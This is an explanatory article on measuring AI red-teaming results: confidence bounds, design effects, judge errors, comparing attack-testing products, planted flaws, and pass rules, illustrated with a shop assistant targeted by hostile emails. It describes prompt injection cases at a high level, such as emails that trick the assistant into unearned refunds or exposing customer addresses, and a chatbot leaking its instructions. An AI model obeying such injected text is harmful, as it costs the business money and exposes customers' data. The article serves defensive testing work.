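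With enough attempts, an attacker will probably succeed at least once, even against a model that rarely fails. Dziemian (2026) reports that the competition behind the Opus 5 benchmark drew more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, an average of about 21,000 per model, and that every model failed at least once. At that volume, a model that failed once in 5,000 attempts would still have had a 98% chance of at least one failure. Each model's attack success rate is therefore much more informative than the fact that they all failed at least once.

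### What zero successes can rule out

In the shop's campaign, all ten attempts to get another customer's address failed. That doesn't put the success probability at zero. With a probability of *p*, *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a lucky run would happen only 5% of the time:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound |
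|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Ten failed attempts are therefore compatible with an assistant that reveals an address one time in four. With about 30 or more attempts, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same bound.

A few successes leave a wide range too. The refund goal succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and an exact 95% confidence interval for its success probability runs from 7% to 65%. Many reports use a simpler formula for the interval:

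p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

Here p̂ is the measured rate. If all 20 attempts fail, the formula gives 0% plus or minus zero, as if the tester had proved that the attack can't work. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) warns that many tests of language models are too small for methods of this kind.

The bounds in the table are also valid only if the judge detects every success. If it misses half of them, 300 attempts without a reported success only rule out rates above about 2%.

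### Why repeats on one goal are weaker evidence

Suppose a tester chooses 50 goals, makes 20 attempts at each and reports the result of all 1,000 attempts. These are not 1,000 independent pieces of evidence about how vulnerable the shop's assistant is to this general kind of attack. Once the first few attempts at a goal have shown that it is easy, the rest mostly confirm this and reveal little about other goals.

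Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from each household, and they measure it with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of attempts per goal, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the results of two attempts at the same goal. ρ is 0 if all goals have the same success probability, and 1 if some goals always succeed and the others never do. Dividing the total number of attempts by the design effect gives the number of independent attempts that would give an equally precise estimate of the average rate.

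With 20 attempts per goal and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 1,000 attempts are equivalent to about 95 independent ones. Even a million attempts at each of the 50 goals would be equivalent to only about 100. If the same 1,000 attempts were spread over 200 goals, with five attempts each, they would be equivalent to about 333.

Even a small correlation between attempts at the same scenario matters when each scenario is repeated many times. In the computer-use test of Opus 5, one scenario had a success rate of about 7.5% and the other 13 had no successes, which gives a ρ of roughly 0.07. With 200 attempts per scenario, the design effect is about 15, so the 2,800 attempts give about as much information as 190 independent ones. This estimate is rough because all the successes came from one scenario.

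A result of zero is harder to correct, because the tester can't estimate ρ without any successes. Counting goals instead of attempts avoids this problem. With auto mode, its strongest set of safeguards, Anthropic found no successful attack on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts in each. If all 1,290 attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate per attempt would be 0.23%. Counting each scenario once gives a more cautious estimate: attacks would succeed within ten attempts in at most 2.3% of such scenarios. Even this estimate treats the 129 scenarios as a random sample of the situations the model will meet, although Anthropic selected them.

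Repeated attempts are still the right evidence about one particular goal. The design effect matters when the shop draws conclusions about goals or attacks it hasn't tested.

Different prompts can also be too similar to count separately. Llewellyn and colleagues studied this with four sets of attacks from the scanner garak, sending each prompt 25 times to two small open models, Pythia and Mamba, each with 2.8 billion parameters. Their method converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups similar prompts, and infers the number of groups from the results. It then estimates one success probability per group and averages over the groups. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

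Giving each group equal weight can also change the success rate itself. If 30 of 40 emails are variations on one idea that works 20% of the time, and the other 10 are separate ideas that never work, 15% of attempts succeed on average, but the average over the 11 ideas is under 2%. The 15% mostly reflects how many variations the author happened to write. The lower figure better summarizes the range of ideas, though a real attacker would soon settle on the one that works.

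In one of the garak sets, the ordinary average was 31% for Mamba and 21% for Pythia, which makes Pythia look clearly more robust. After the correction, the figures were 26% and 24%. The corrected method also predicted results for held-out prompts better, with errors 4% to 73% smaller across the tests.

Mamba's corrected interval, however, ran from 24% to 28%, narrower than the ordinary method's 22% to 40%. The correction is supposed to account for there being less independent evidence, which would normally widen an interval. The narrow interval describes the average over the groups already in the list. It doesn't cover kinds of attack that the list leaves out, so a tester can't use it to predict how the model would do against a different list.

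### How judge errors build up

The last section's example of ten failed attempts, with a 40% chance of at least one false success, extends to any number of attempts. With a false positive rate of *f* and independent errors, a goal that the attacker never achieves still counts as achieved with probability 1 − (1 − f)ᴷ. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a 1% error rate and 50 attempts, where about 39.5% of goals would count as achieved although every attack failed. Other combinations give:

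| False positive rate | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39.5% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |

With 100 attempts per goal, a judge with a 1% false positive rate would count 63% of goals as broken on a perfectly secure assistant. A perfect judge would count the same share for an assistant on which each attempt has a real 1% chance of success. Readers can't distinguish these two cases from the reported rate alone.

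Missed successes matter less as the number of attempts grows. If an attack on a goal really succeeds five times and the judge has an independent 10% chance of missing each success, the judge will miss all five only once in 100,000 cases. With many attempts, judge errors therefore mostly raise the any-of-K rate.

Real judges often repeat the same mistake. A judge that misreads how the assistant refuses one particular request may count nearly every refusal of that request as a success and make no errors elsewhere. The false positives then affect one goal instead of spreading over many. A false positive rate measured on single responses is therefore not enough to correct an any-of-K rate, and the correction formula from the last section can't be applied directly. Nguyen and colleagues recommend validating the whole procedure, including how it selects the response that decides each goal.

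When successes are rare, a tester can also have a person read every response the judge flagged. With 50 goals and 100 attempts at each, a judge with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag about 50 of the 5,000 responses. A person can read those 50, along with any real successes, in an afternoon or less. A goal then counts as achieved only if a person has confirmed at least one success.

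## Comparing security testing products with one another

If two vendors test the shop's assistant and one reports a higher attack success rate, its product may have better attacks. It may also have made more attempts per goal, or its judge may have counted refusals as successes. Conventional security scanners are easier to compare because buyers can run them on software with known flaws.

### Scoring a conventional scanner

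The best-known software of this kind is the OWASP Benchmark, a free test application from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. Version 1.2, released in 2016, has just under 3,000 small test cases. Each contains either one real flaw or one piece of code that looks dangerous but is safe. In some of the safe cases, for example, the program replaces the visitor's input with a fixed value before building the database query, so an attacker cannot exploit it. OWASP includes a file with the correct answer for every case.

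The score uses the same two rates as for a judge, but applies them to the whole scanner. The true positive rate is now the share of real flaws that the scanner reports, and the false positive rate is the share of safe cases that it reports:

score = 100 × (TPR − FPR)

In OWASP's example, a scanner with a true positive rate of 98% and a false positive rate of 5% scores 93. A scanner that flags every case scores zero even though it finds all the flaws, and a scanner that reports nothing also scores zero.

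Even here, people dispute the right answers. OWASP removed one group of test cases after several vendors objected that OWASP had wrongly labelled them safe. SonarSource's *Takeaways from building a SAST product* describes how the company discarded 372 of the 1,572 injection cases because it disagreed with them or thought them irrelevant, then scored its own scanner 84 on the rest. Fluid Attacks' *OWASP Benchmark results* claims a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% for the company's scanner. Because the test and its answer key are public, a perfect score may show little more than that the vendor kept working on its scanner until it passed.

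OWASP also warns that most of the test cases are much simpler than real applications. When a scanner uses a language model, the model may also have seen the tests in training. *OpenAnt* (2026) raises this concern and cites research in which such scanners were on average 10.5% more accurate on artificial test sets than on flaws from real software.

### Why there is no answer key for an AI application

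Nobody can list every way to talk the shop's assistant into a refund, so the total number of weaknesses is unknown. If product A finds six weaknesses and product B finds four, A may have found six out of seven or six out of sixty. Without the total, nobody can calculate either product's true positive rate.

It's also unclear what counts as one weakness. Suppose one email claims to come from the warehouse manager and another from the shop's owner, and the assistant grants a refund in both cases because it accepts any claim of authority. A product could report two findings although the developer has one problem to fix. Counting such variants separately can also make a set of tests look more varied than it is. *VAST* (2026), a collection of practice targets for AI agents that attack software, therefore counts the underlying mechanisms separately from the versions generated from them.

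Products also find some weaknesses in only some campaigns. Suppose the assistant has ten weaknesses. Product A finds the same five in every campaign, while product B has a 50% chance of finding each of the ten. Both find five per campaign on average, but after five campaigns A still has five and B has probably found nine or ten. A single campaign can't show this difference, and it may make one product look better by chance, because B would find at most three weaknesses or at least seven in about a third of its campaigns.

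### When the weaker attacks report the higher rate

Suppose products A and B both test the shop's assistant, each with its own judge, and someone has measured how often each judge is wrong:

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported ASR (share of attempts) | 12% | 4% |
| Judge's true positive rate | 90% | 80% |
| Judge's false positive rate | 10% | 1% |
| Corrected success rate | 2.5% | 3.8% |
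| Reported successes in 1,000 attempts | 120 | 40 |
| Real ones among them, on average | 22.5 | 30.4 |

The corrected rates are (0.12 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) for A and (0.04 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01) for B, using the formula in the section on judges. B's attacks succeed more often, although A reports three times B's success rate. The shop's developer would read 120 reports from A to find 22 or 23 real successes, and 40 from B to find 30.

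The corrected order isn't certain either. With 1,000 attempts per product, sampling error alone gives the gap of 1.3 percentage points a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If people labelled 200 failed attempts to estimate A's false positive rate, uncertainty in that estimate contributes a standard deviation of 2.6 points to A's corrected rate. Scoring both products' attempts with the same judge avoids relying on two sets of error rates, but that judge may still make more mistakes on one product's attempts than on the other's.

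Brokman and colleagues describe the open-source scanners garak and Giskard as sets of attacks that each come with their own judge, with more than 20 such pairs in garak and nine in Giskard. Comparing the two scanners' totals therefore compares attacks and judges at once. Erez and colleagues report that garak's scores for the same saved responses could vary by up to 33% in either direction depending on the judge. Evaluators can rescore a garak campaign because its reports contain every prompt and response.

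Even a correctly measured success rate can be a poor way to rank products. A product that finds one email that works as an attack and sends it 1,000 times will have a high success rate but only one finding. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish describing what particular attacks did to a particular system from claiming that one attack method is better in general. For a buyer, the useful comparison is how many different weaknesses each product finds with the same effort.

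### Planted flaws and hidden flags

Although nobody knows all of an application's weaknesses, a tester can add some and check which ones a product finds. The shop could build a copy of its assistant with ten planted flaws. In one, the order lookup shows any customer's record to anyone who gives an order number. In another, the assistant has instructions to trust customers who say the warehouse has their parcel. The lookup flaw is in ordinary code and works every time, but the model may follow the bad instruction only sometimes. The tester should therefore try each planted flaw many times before the trial, because it would be unfair to mark a product down for missing a flaw that works once in a thousand attempts.

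Testers can automate scoring by hiding a secret string, called a flag, behind each flaw. A product that submits the string must have got past the defences. *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) used 70 challenges of this kind to compare language models as attackers. The challenges include prompt injection, leaking a model's instructions and breaking into the system around the model. Each model had ten runs per challenge, of up to 100 steps each.

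| Attacking model | Challenges solved at least once | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43 of 70 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39 of 70 | 34.3% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 34 of 70 | 36.9% |

Gemini solved more challenges than GPT-4.5, but a smaller share of its runs succeeded. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 during the study, so GPT-4.5 averaged only 5.2 runs per challenge and had fewer chances to solve each one at least once. These models are now old, but any comparison of products could confuse the number of challenges solved with the share of runs that succeeded.

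AIRTBench runs every model it compares in the same harness, a program that gives the model tools and passes on its commands. Dawson and colleagues point out that a score reflects the model and the harness together. A commercial testing product also combines a model with a harness, so a buyer can't work out the product's score from the model's AIRTBench score.

The flags also make the task different from a real test, because the model starts with the information that a flag exists and that somebody has found it before. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites an experiment by Carlini and colleagues in which AI agents did four to six times better on puzzles of this kind than on the code of real defences. Almost all the AIRTBench challenges are also public, so their solutions may be in training data.

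Planted flaws need checking too. *VAST* withdrew seven topics after an audit. The targets ran and a sample attack worked, but this didn't prove that the attack used the flaw the topic was supposed to contain. A product could get credit for finding a flaw that wasn't there.

Some benchmarks use real flaws instead. *AgentXploit* (2026) collected 72 publicly known flaws from 12 AI agent projects, checked each by hand, and packaged them with fixed software versions and an automatic test of whether an attack worked. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) proposes that organisations use flaws confirmed in their own code by penetration tests, bug bounty reports and staff. The shop could likewise keep an old version of its assistant in which somebody once found a way to get refunds. These targets are more realistic, but the answer key still contains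 only what earlier testers found, so a product gets no credit for finding flaws they missed.

Products that run as agents may also find the test's answers, by accident or by looking for them. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that assess software flaws, ran the agents in containers without access to the labels and removed the code's version history. The shop should likewise keep its list of planted flaws away from the products and off any system that its test assistant can search.

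### Four scanners on the same 345 injections

Mecca, Verna and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLSECURER*, compared their own scanner with three others on known prompt injections. The scanners read skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that people install to give an AI agent new abilities. None of the scanners attacks a running application, so the results don't show which product would find the most problems in the shop's assistant. The study's scoring method is still useful here.

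The researchers hid 180 injections in 20 ordinary skills, nine in separate copies of each, and took 165 more from a benchmark called Skill-Inject. They recorded exactly what each injection had changed. That allowed them to measure both how often a scanner reported anything at all and how often it reported the injection. These are the results for the 180, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the model inside all four scanners:

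| Scanner | Reported anything | Reported the injection | Findings | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillSecurer (the authors' own) | 100% | 100% | 198 | $12.13 |
| SkillSpector (NVIDIA) | 99.4% | 99.4% | 757 | $24.29 |
| Skill Scanner (Cisco) | 95.6% | 93.9% | 691 | $12.66 |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | 96.7% | 53.9–93.9% | 182 | $30.26 |

AI-Infra-Guard has a range because some of its findings are vague. A finding that only warns of data theft, for example, may or may not refer to an injection. A separate model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared the three rival scanners' findings with the recorded injections. The lower figure counts only confirmed matches, and the upper figure adds plausible ones. The width of the range matters to a buyer because the shop's developer would have to interpret the same vague findings. People checked 64 cases and agreed with the model on 52. Ten of the 12 disagreements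 were about AI-Infra-Guard, so its true rate could lie outside the range.

The number of findings is almost useless for ranking the scanners. SkillSpector reported 757 findings for 180 injections, and it reported the same passage more than once under different labels in 173 of the 179 skills it flagged. Cisco's scanner reported at least one finding for each of the 165 skills from Skill-Inject but identified the injection in only about 79% of them, so counting any finding as a detection would have given it a perfect score.

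The language model inside the scanner also made a large difference. With DeepSeek V4 Pro in place of Sonnet 5, the share of injected skills in which a scanner reported anything fell by 7 to 20 percentage points. Without any language model, Cisco's scanner found 2% of the 180 injections and NVIDIA's found about 25%.

The main result, that only SkillSecurer found every injection, is weak evidence that it is the best scanner. It beat NVIDIA's scanner by one injection out of 180 and two out of 165. The results table gives one figure per combination and doesn't show how much it would change if the scan were repeated. The design also favours SkillSecurer. The researchers hid the 180 injections only in skills on which their own scanner had reported nothing. They chose Sonnet 5 because it worked best with their scanner on the 165 Skill-Inject cases, then used the same cases for the comparison. They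 also used a different procedure to score their own scanner than to score its rivals.

False alarms are harder to compare, because the four scanners didn't all scan the same harmless skills. Mecca and colleagues ran their scanner, SkillSecurer, on 130 skills that another benchmark had labelled normal. It flagged 45 of them, with 87 findings in total. Human reviewers rejected 15% of these findings, and Mecca and colleagues compared that figure with published false positive rates of 42% for NVIDIA's scanner and 84% for Cisco's. But those rates are probably the share of harmless skills that each scanner flagged, in which case the comparable figure for SkillSecurer is 35%.

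The reviewers confirmed 74 of the 87 findings as real weaknesses, although nobody had planted them. Evaluators therefore have to check a safe control as carefully as a planted flaw. Otherwise a product that finds a real problem in the "safe" version scores worse than one that misses it.

### What fuzz testing learned earlier

For years, researchers have compared testers that behave randomly. A fuzz tester, or fuzzer, feeds a program randomly altered inputs and records which ones make it crash. Two runs of the same fuzzer can find different bugs, as can two campaigns by the same model-driven attacker. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) examined 32 papers about new fuzzers and found problems in every evaluation. Nearly three fifths of the papers seemed to compare single runs.

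"Evaluating Fuzz Testing" compared a popular fuzzer, AFL, with an improved version, AFLFast. On one program, a single run of AFL found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and a single run of AFLFast found about 800. Over 30 runs, however, the median was 400 for AFL and about 1,250 for AFLFast, so anyone who saw only those two single runs would have picked the wrong fuzzer.

The time limit could reverse the order as well. In another test on the same program, AFL was ahead after 6 hours and behind after 24. The starting inputs also mattered. Starting from an empty file, AFLFast found more than 1,000 crashes, but from a small real file it found 24, against 23 for AFL. AFLFast's advantage also depended on the target, as it did better on one group of programs but had no statistically significant lead on two programs that process images.

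Klees and colleagues also showed that counting findings can mislead badly. A common method had classed 57,142 crashing inputs to one program as distinct. When the researchers applied the program's later repairs, nine of those repairs fixed all the crashes. AFLFast had found many more "unique" crashes than AFL, but in a given run it was only slightly more likely to find more bugs.

Later studies turned these lessons into rules. *Magma* (2020), a set of programs with known bugs, requires the same starting inputs and running time for every fuzzer, with repeated trials. *UNIFUZZ* (2020) measures how many bugs a fuzzer finds, how quickly and consistently it finds them, and how much overhead it adds. Researchers have been slow to adopt the stricter recommendations, though. None of the evaluations listed in *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) used the 30 trials that Klees and colleagues recommend,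 and only one reported a standard measure of how large the difference between fuzzers was. *SoK* (2024), a later review, still recommends running enough repeated trials and using statistical tests.

One standard measure is the chance that a random campaign by product A finds more than a random campaign by product B. The tester compares every campaign by A with every campaign by B:

Â = (pairs in which A found more + half of the ties) / all pairs

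Suppose product A finds 5, 6, 6, 7 and 8 planted flaws in five campaigns, and product B finds 4, 5, 5, 6 and 9. Pairing each of A's campaigns with each of B's gives 25 pairs, of which A wins 15 and ties 4. A tie counts as half a win, so Â is (15 + 2)/25, or 0.68. A value of 0.5 would mean neither product has an advantage. By the Mann-Whitney U test, which uses the same pairs, two equally good products would differ at least this much by chance roughly 40% of the time. With 30 campaigns per product and the same pattern of results, that probability would be under 2%.

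Thirty campaigns may be affordable. The most expensive scan in the table of four scanners cost about $30, so 30 repeats would cost about $900, though they could cost much more if the vendor charges per campaign. Fuzzing is also easier to score, because a crash is usually obvious and most programs crash again when they receive the same input. A comparison of AI testing products also has to account for variation in the target and the judge.

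### A fair trial, step by step

A fair trial of products for the shop could go like this:

1. The tester builds at least three test assistants with different models and instructions, so that the result doesn't depend on one target, and plants ten flaws in each. Before every campaign, the tester restores the data that the assistant reads. The model settings and filters stay as customers would get them, and the products take turns during the same hours.

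2. Each assistant gets a control version in which ordinary code blocks the planted flaws. In the control, for example, the refund tool itself checks the warehouse record. If a product claims to have got a refund this way, a person checks the claim, because it may be a false alarm or a real flaw that nobody had planted.

3. The vendors set up their products on practice goals. The tester then writes new goals based on invented shop rules that no public attack list contains, and uses new secret markers. A product that does well only on the practice goals probably owes its score to tuning.

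4. Every product may send the same number of messages to the target, say 500 per campaign. Counting conversations would give an advantage to products that hold long ones. The tester records money and time separately, as *RealVuln* (2026), a comparison of code scanners, does by logging the tokens and the price of each scan. Vendors may choose their own settings and models, but the trial publishes them, along with the version numbers, as the OWASP Benchmark's rules require.

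5. Each product runs ten campaigns on every version of every target, or 30 if the first ten leave the order unclear. The tester decides this rule before seeing any results and clears the product's memory between campaigns, so that it can't use what it learned in the last one.

6. The tester saves every message and tool call and scores them all with one judge that doesn't know which product made the attempt. For refunds the judge is the payment log. For goals that need a language model as judge, people label samples from every product to check that the judge treats them alike. A product may still use its own judge to guide its attacks, since that is part of what the customer buys.

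7. To find out which planted flaw an attack used, the tester repairs only that flaw and sends the attack again many times. If it stops working, the product gets credit for that flaw once, however many emails it used. This is the method that reduced 57,142 crashes to nine repairs. Successes that don't depend on any planted flaw go in a separate list.

Suppose A finds an average of 6.4 of the ten planted flaws, as in the example above, and B finds 5.8. On the control version, A wrongly reports an average of 3 of the ten flaws and B wrongly reports 0.5. By OWASP's formula, A scores 64 − 30 = 34 and B scores 58 − 5 = 53. Most buyers should prefer B. A buyer with time to check every report might still choose A if more campaigns confirm that it finds more flaws.

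Such a trial takes 360 campaigns and 180,000 messages if two products each run 30 campaigns against both versions of three targets. A laboratory could take this on, or a group of companies could share the work. A company working alone can use one target, its control and ten campaigns per product, but it will detect only large differences between products.

The winning product may also not be the best one for another company. CSET gives the example of a bank that hires people to test its security. Lockpicks help them test the doors, but could reveal that they are testers if they try to deceive the staff. A product that is good at getting unearned refunds may be poor at extracting customers' addresses, so the trial should report each kind of flaw separately so that buyers can compare products on the kinds that worry them.

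### OWASP's advice to buyers

In February 2026, OWASP published *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0*, a guide for companies choosing a testing firm or product. It covers both simple chatbots and assistants that can use tools. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, buyers should look for attacks over several messages, tests made for the particular application, and human checks of serious findings. The warning signs include stock jailbreak lists sold as original work, promises of complete coverage, and tests that cover only the model's text and not what it does with its tools.

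OWASP also wants vendors to report specific measures, such as the jailbreak success rate and the rate of unsafe tool calls, and to explain how they calculate any overall score. Both demands are sensible, and the shop should turn down a vendor that can't show how it counted a success.

But a list of measures doesn't make two vendors' figures comparable. Help Net Security's account mentions no minimum number of campaigns, no limit on a judge's error rates and no success rate that would count as good or bad. Products A and B in the example could both follow the guide by reporting a jailbreak success rate, and the shop would still choose the product with the weaker attacks.

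Reproducibility should also be reported as a number. OWASP asks for logs that allow an exact replay of a multi-step attack, but the log of one success doesn't show how often the attack works. The shop should ask for that rate and for the number of separate campaigns in which the product found the attack.

The German testing firm usd, in its review *OWASP “Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0”* (2026), calls OWASP's guide solid but quite general in places. It objects that even a supposedly simple chatbot may have access to sensitive data. This is convincing, since the shop's assistant looks like a simple chatbot but can pay out money. The firm also objects that the guide gives automated tools too much prominence, but it has an interest in saying so because it sells tests by human experts.

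The guide is most useful for excluding unsuitable vendors. To choose among the rest, the shop needs to run a trial, or at least get the saved attempts from each product and score them all with the same judge.

### Who chooses the target and who owns the tester

A vendor that publishes its own results usually chooses the target, the number of attempts and the judge. It can pick an old model that is easy to attack and still report only accurate numbers. Dreadnode's success rate of about 85% against Llama Scout, for example, came from its own researchers testing a target they had chosen. Dreadnode also built AIRTBench and runs the platform that hosts its challenges. A computer checks the flags, which leaves less room for generous scoring, but Dreadnode still decided which skills the challenges would measure.

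Independent results are hard to get even for conventional scanners. OWASP published scores for free tools on its benchmark, but released only an average and anonymous scorecards for six commercial ones. It warns that a product's licence may forbid customers from publishing their results. Before signing a contract, the shop should therefore ask for the right to publish its results, or at least to share them with other customers.

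A testing product may also belong to a company whose models it tests. In March, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy Promptfoo, which makes a widely used open-source tool for attacking AI applications. OpenAI said more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies trusted Promptfoo's tools. It planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for AI agents, and continue the open-source project. The purchase was still subject to closing conditions, and the price was not public, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026).

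This gives OpenAI a reason to prefer that the tool finds few embarrassing weaknesses in its own models and many in its competitors'. Nothing in the announcement suggests that it would act on this, and it also has reasons to want the weaknesses found, since they can harm its customers. NVIDIA, which maintains garak, and Microsoft, which maintains PyRIT, are in the same position because they also sell AI products. Outsiders can inspect the attacks and the judge when the code is open, but they can't inspect attacks that a company adds only to its paid service.

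A plan for outside testing already exists for protective products, such as filters that block prompt injections. SecureIQLab (2026), a testing laboratory, published it through AMTSO, an industry body that sets standards for security tests. The plan includes tests for false alarms and a stage at which vendors can dispute their results. Buyers of attack products could ask for the same. Until they get it, a shop that runs its assistant on an OpenAI model and tests it with Promptfoo can have a second, unrelated product attack the same test copy of the assistant and compare which planted flaws each product finds.

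## What a passing result can mean

Once the shop has chosen a testing product, it has to decide which results count as a pass. In its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which issues voluntary guidelines on testing, rejects a single pass mark for all applications. It says each organisation has to set its own, because a medical diagnosis application needs more accuracy than one that answers general enquiries.

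The shop first has to choose what kind of rule to use. Six are possible:

| Rule | The shop's assistant passes if |
|---|---|
| Fixed suite | none of 200 saved emails succeeds |
| Rate below a limit | the upper confidence bound on the success rate is below 0.1% per attempt |
| No worse than before | the new version's success rate is at most one percentage point above the old version's |
| Attacker effort | a skilled tester gets no unearned refund within three days |
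| Limited consequences | an assistant that obeyed every hostile email still couldn't do serious harm |
| Process and coverage | the team has run every test on an agreed list and dealt with the findings |

The same assistant can pass under one rule and fail under another. For example, an assistant that grants unearned refunds 30% of the time but can never pay out more than a few dollars would fail a rule based on how often a fixed suite of attacks succeeds, but pass a rule based on how much harm those attacks can cause.

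### No success in a fixed suite

A pass here means that 200 particular emails failed on one occasion. Showing this requires only the saved emails, a log of what the assistant did with each one, and a judge that recognises successful attacks. The rule works well for catching old flaws that come back. IMDA also uses it for the worst outcomes, such as illegal content, for which it sets a benchmark threshold of zero. But it cautions that a pass shows only that the developer has dealt with the known cases, and that the application may still produce such content in rare cases.

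An insecure assistant can pass by luck. Suppose 20 of the 200 emails each get a refund 5% of the time. If the shop sends every email once, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that none of those 20 gets a refund. Sending each email ten times almost removes this problem.

Repeating tests more times doesn't show how an application handles attacks that aren't in the suite. In CAISI's January 2025 post, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the strongest known attack on an agent succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on some of the agent's office tasks and tried them on the rest. The best one succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in three other simulated environments. The agent's model dates from October 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to current models, but fixed suites still have the same limitation.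 *Prompt Injection Testing Without Publishing a Misuse Manual* cites a similar 2025 result by Zhan and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks got past all eight defences they tested. NVISO describes an unnamed team whose chatbot passed a suite of known jailbreaks, then revealed its instructions to a user two days after launch.

What a pass means also depends on where the suite's attacks came from. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes the contest in which all 13 models failed at least once. It reports that attacks developed on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. If the shop collects its emails by attacking a weak model, a stronger model will probably pass whether or not it has flaws of its own. General lists of attacks also have limits, which IMDA illustrates with CheckMate,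 a service that checks suspected scams on WhatsApp. The testing company Advai began with public benchmarks for a quick first view, but needed attacks written for the service, including 386 written by people, to look for weaknesses unique to it.

Testers can also make a suite easier without meaning to. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a community guide, advises them to remove attacks whose consequences they would accept and to keep those attacks in case circumstances change. This saves work, but a result of "no successes" then depends partly on which attacks were removed. An assistant that refuses every refund request would also pass, so the guide recommends including tests with harmless requests.

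### A success rate below a limit

Under this rule, the shop sets a limit and passes if the upper confidence bound is below it. A pass means the true success probability is probably below the limit for a stated attacker, number of attempts and definition of success.

For a limit of 0.1% per attempt, the shop needs about 3,000 independent attempts without a success. Allowing one success raises this to about 4,700 attempts, and allowing two raises it to about 6,300. The shop should choose the number of attempts beforehand, because a tester who keeps adding attempts until the bound drops below the limit will pass too many insecure assistants.

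An average over many goals can hide a serious flaw. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 emails ask for an unearned refund, each with a 5% chance of success, and the other 2,970 have different goals and never succeed. There is then about a one in five chance that all 3,000 attempts fail (0.95³⁰ = 21%) and the shop passes, even though one refund email in twenty works on average. To avoid this, the shop can set a separate limit for each goal and make enough attempts at each goal to check that limit.

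The result can also depend on the choice of attacker. With a limit of 20% and enough attempts, CAISI's agent would have passed against the known attacks and failed by a wide margin against the new ones.

### Where the limit could come from

The shop can derive a limit from the loss it is willing to bear. With *N* hostile attempts a month, a success probability of *p* and a loss of *L* per success,

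expected loss per month = N × p × L

With 5,000 hostile attempts a month, each with a 0.1% chance of success, the shop should expect five successes a month. If the refund tool caps each refund at $50, those five successes would cost at most $250, which many shops would tolerate. The same success rate may be intolerable if each success exposes a customer record.

If the shop decides on the largest expected loss it will accept, *B*, it can solve for the limit:

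p_max = B / (N × L)

Here are the limits for an accepted loss of $500 a month, with invented costs for each kind of success:

| Cost of one success | Limit per attempt | Attempts needed, all failed |
|---|---|---|
| $50 (capped refund) | 0.2% | 1,500 |
| $500 (refund without a cap) | 0.02% | 15,000 |
| $5,000 (exposed customer record) | 0.002% | 150,000 |

The cap on refunds limits how much the shop loses in a successful attack, so fewer test attempts are enough to show that its expected loss is acceptable. Without the cap, the shop needs ten times as many.

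For customer records, an average loss may be the wrong target, because the shop can't undo an exposure by paying for it. It might instead want at most a 1% chance of any exposure in a year. With 60,000 hostile attempts a year, each attempt's chance of success would have to be below about one in six million. To show that, the shop would need about 18 million test attempts, all of them failing. No realistic test campaign can run that many, so the shop needs a rule that doesn't depend on a measured rate.

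The calculation also depends on guesses, because the shop doesn't know before launch how many hostile emails it will get. Five successes is an average, so even if the estimate is right and the successes are independent, about 3% of months will bring ten or more. A larger error comes from assuming that next month's attacks will resemble the tester's. If somebody finds an email that works 30% of the time and shares it, 5,000 attempts would bring 1,500 refunds and cost $75,000. A monthly cap on everything the assistant pays out would limit that loss, but an attacker could use up the cap and leave honest customers waiting for staff to refund them.

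### No worse than the previous version

When a shop has no clear absolute limit, IMDA suggests comparing the assistant with, for example, its previous version, the underlying model or the people who used to do the work. A pass against the previous version means the change has not made the assistant noticeably less secure. To show this, the shop runs matching campaigns against both versions, after deciding how much worse the new one can do and still pass.

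Finding no statistically significant difference between two versions isn't enough for a pass. Suppose 4 of 40 attempts succeed against the old version and 7 of 40 against the new one. The difference isn't significant, but its approximate 95% confidence interval runs from the new version being 7.5 percentage points better to it being 22.5 points worse. If the shop accepts an increase in the attack success rate of less than one point, it should record a pass only when the upper end of the interval is below one point, which takes far more attempts.

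If the old version was insecure, the new one can be just as insecure and pass. Small losses can also add up, because ten releases in a row can each be almost one point worse than the last. The shop can prevent this by also comparing each release with one fixed reference version, as long as the provider still offers the model that version uses.

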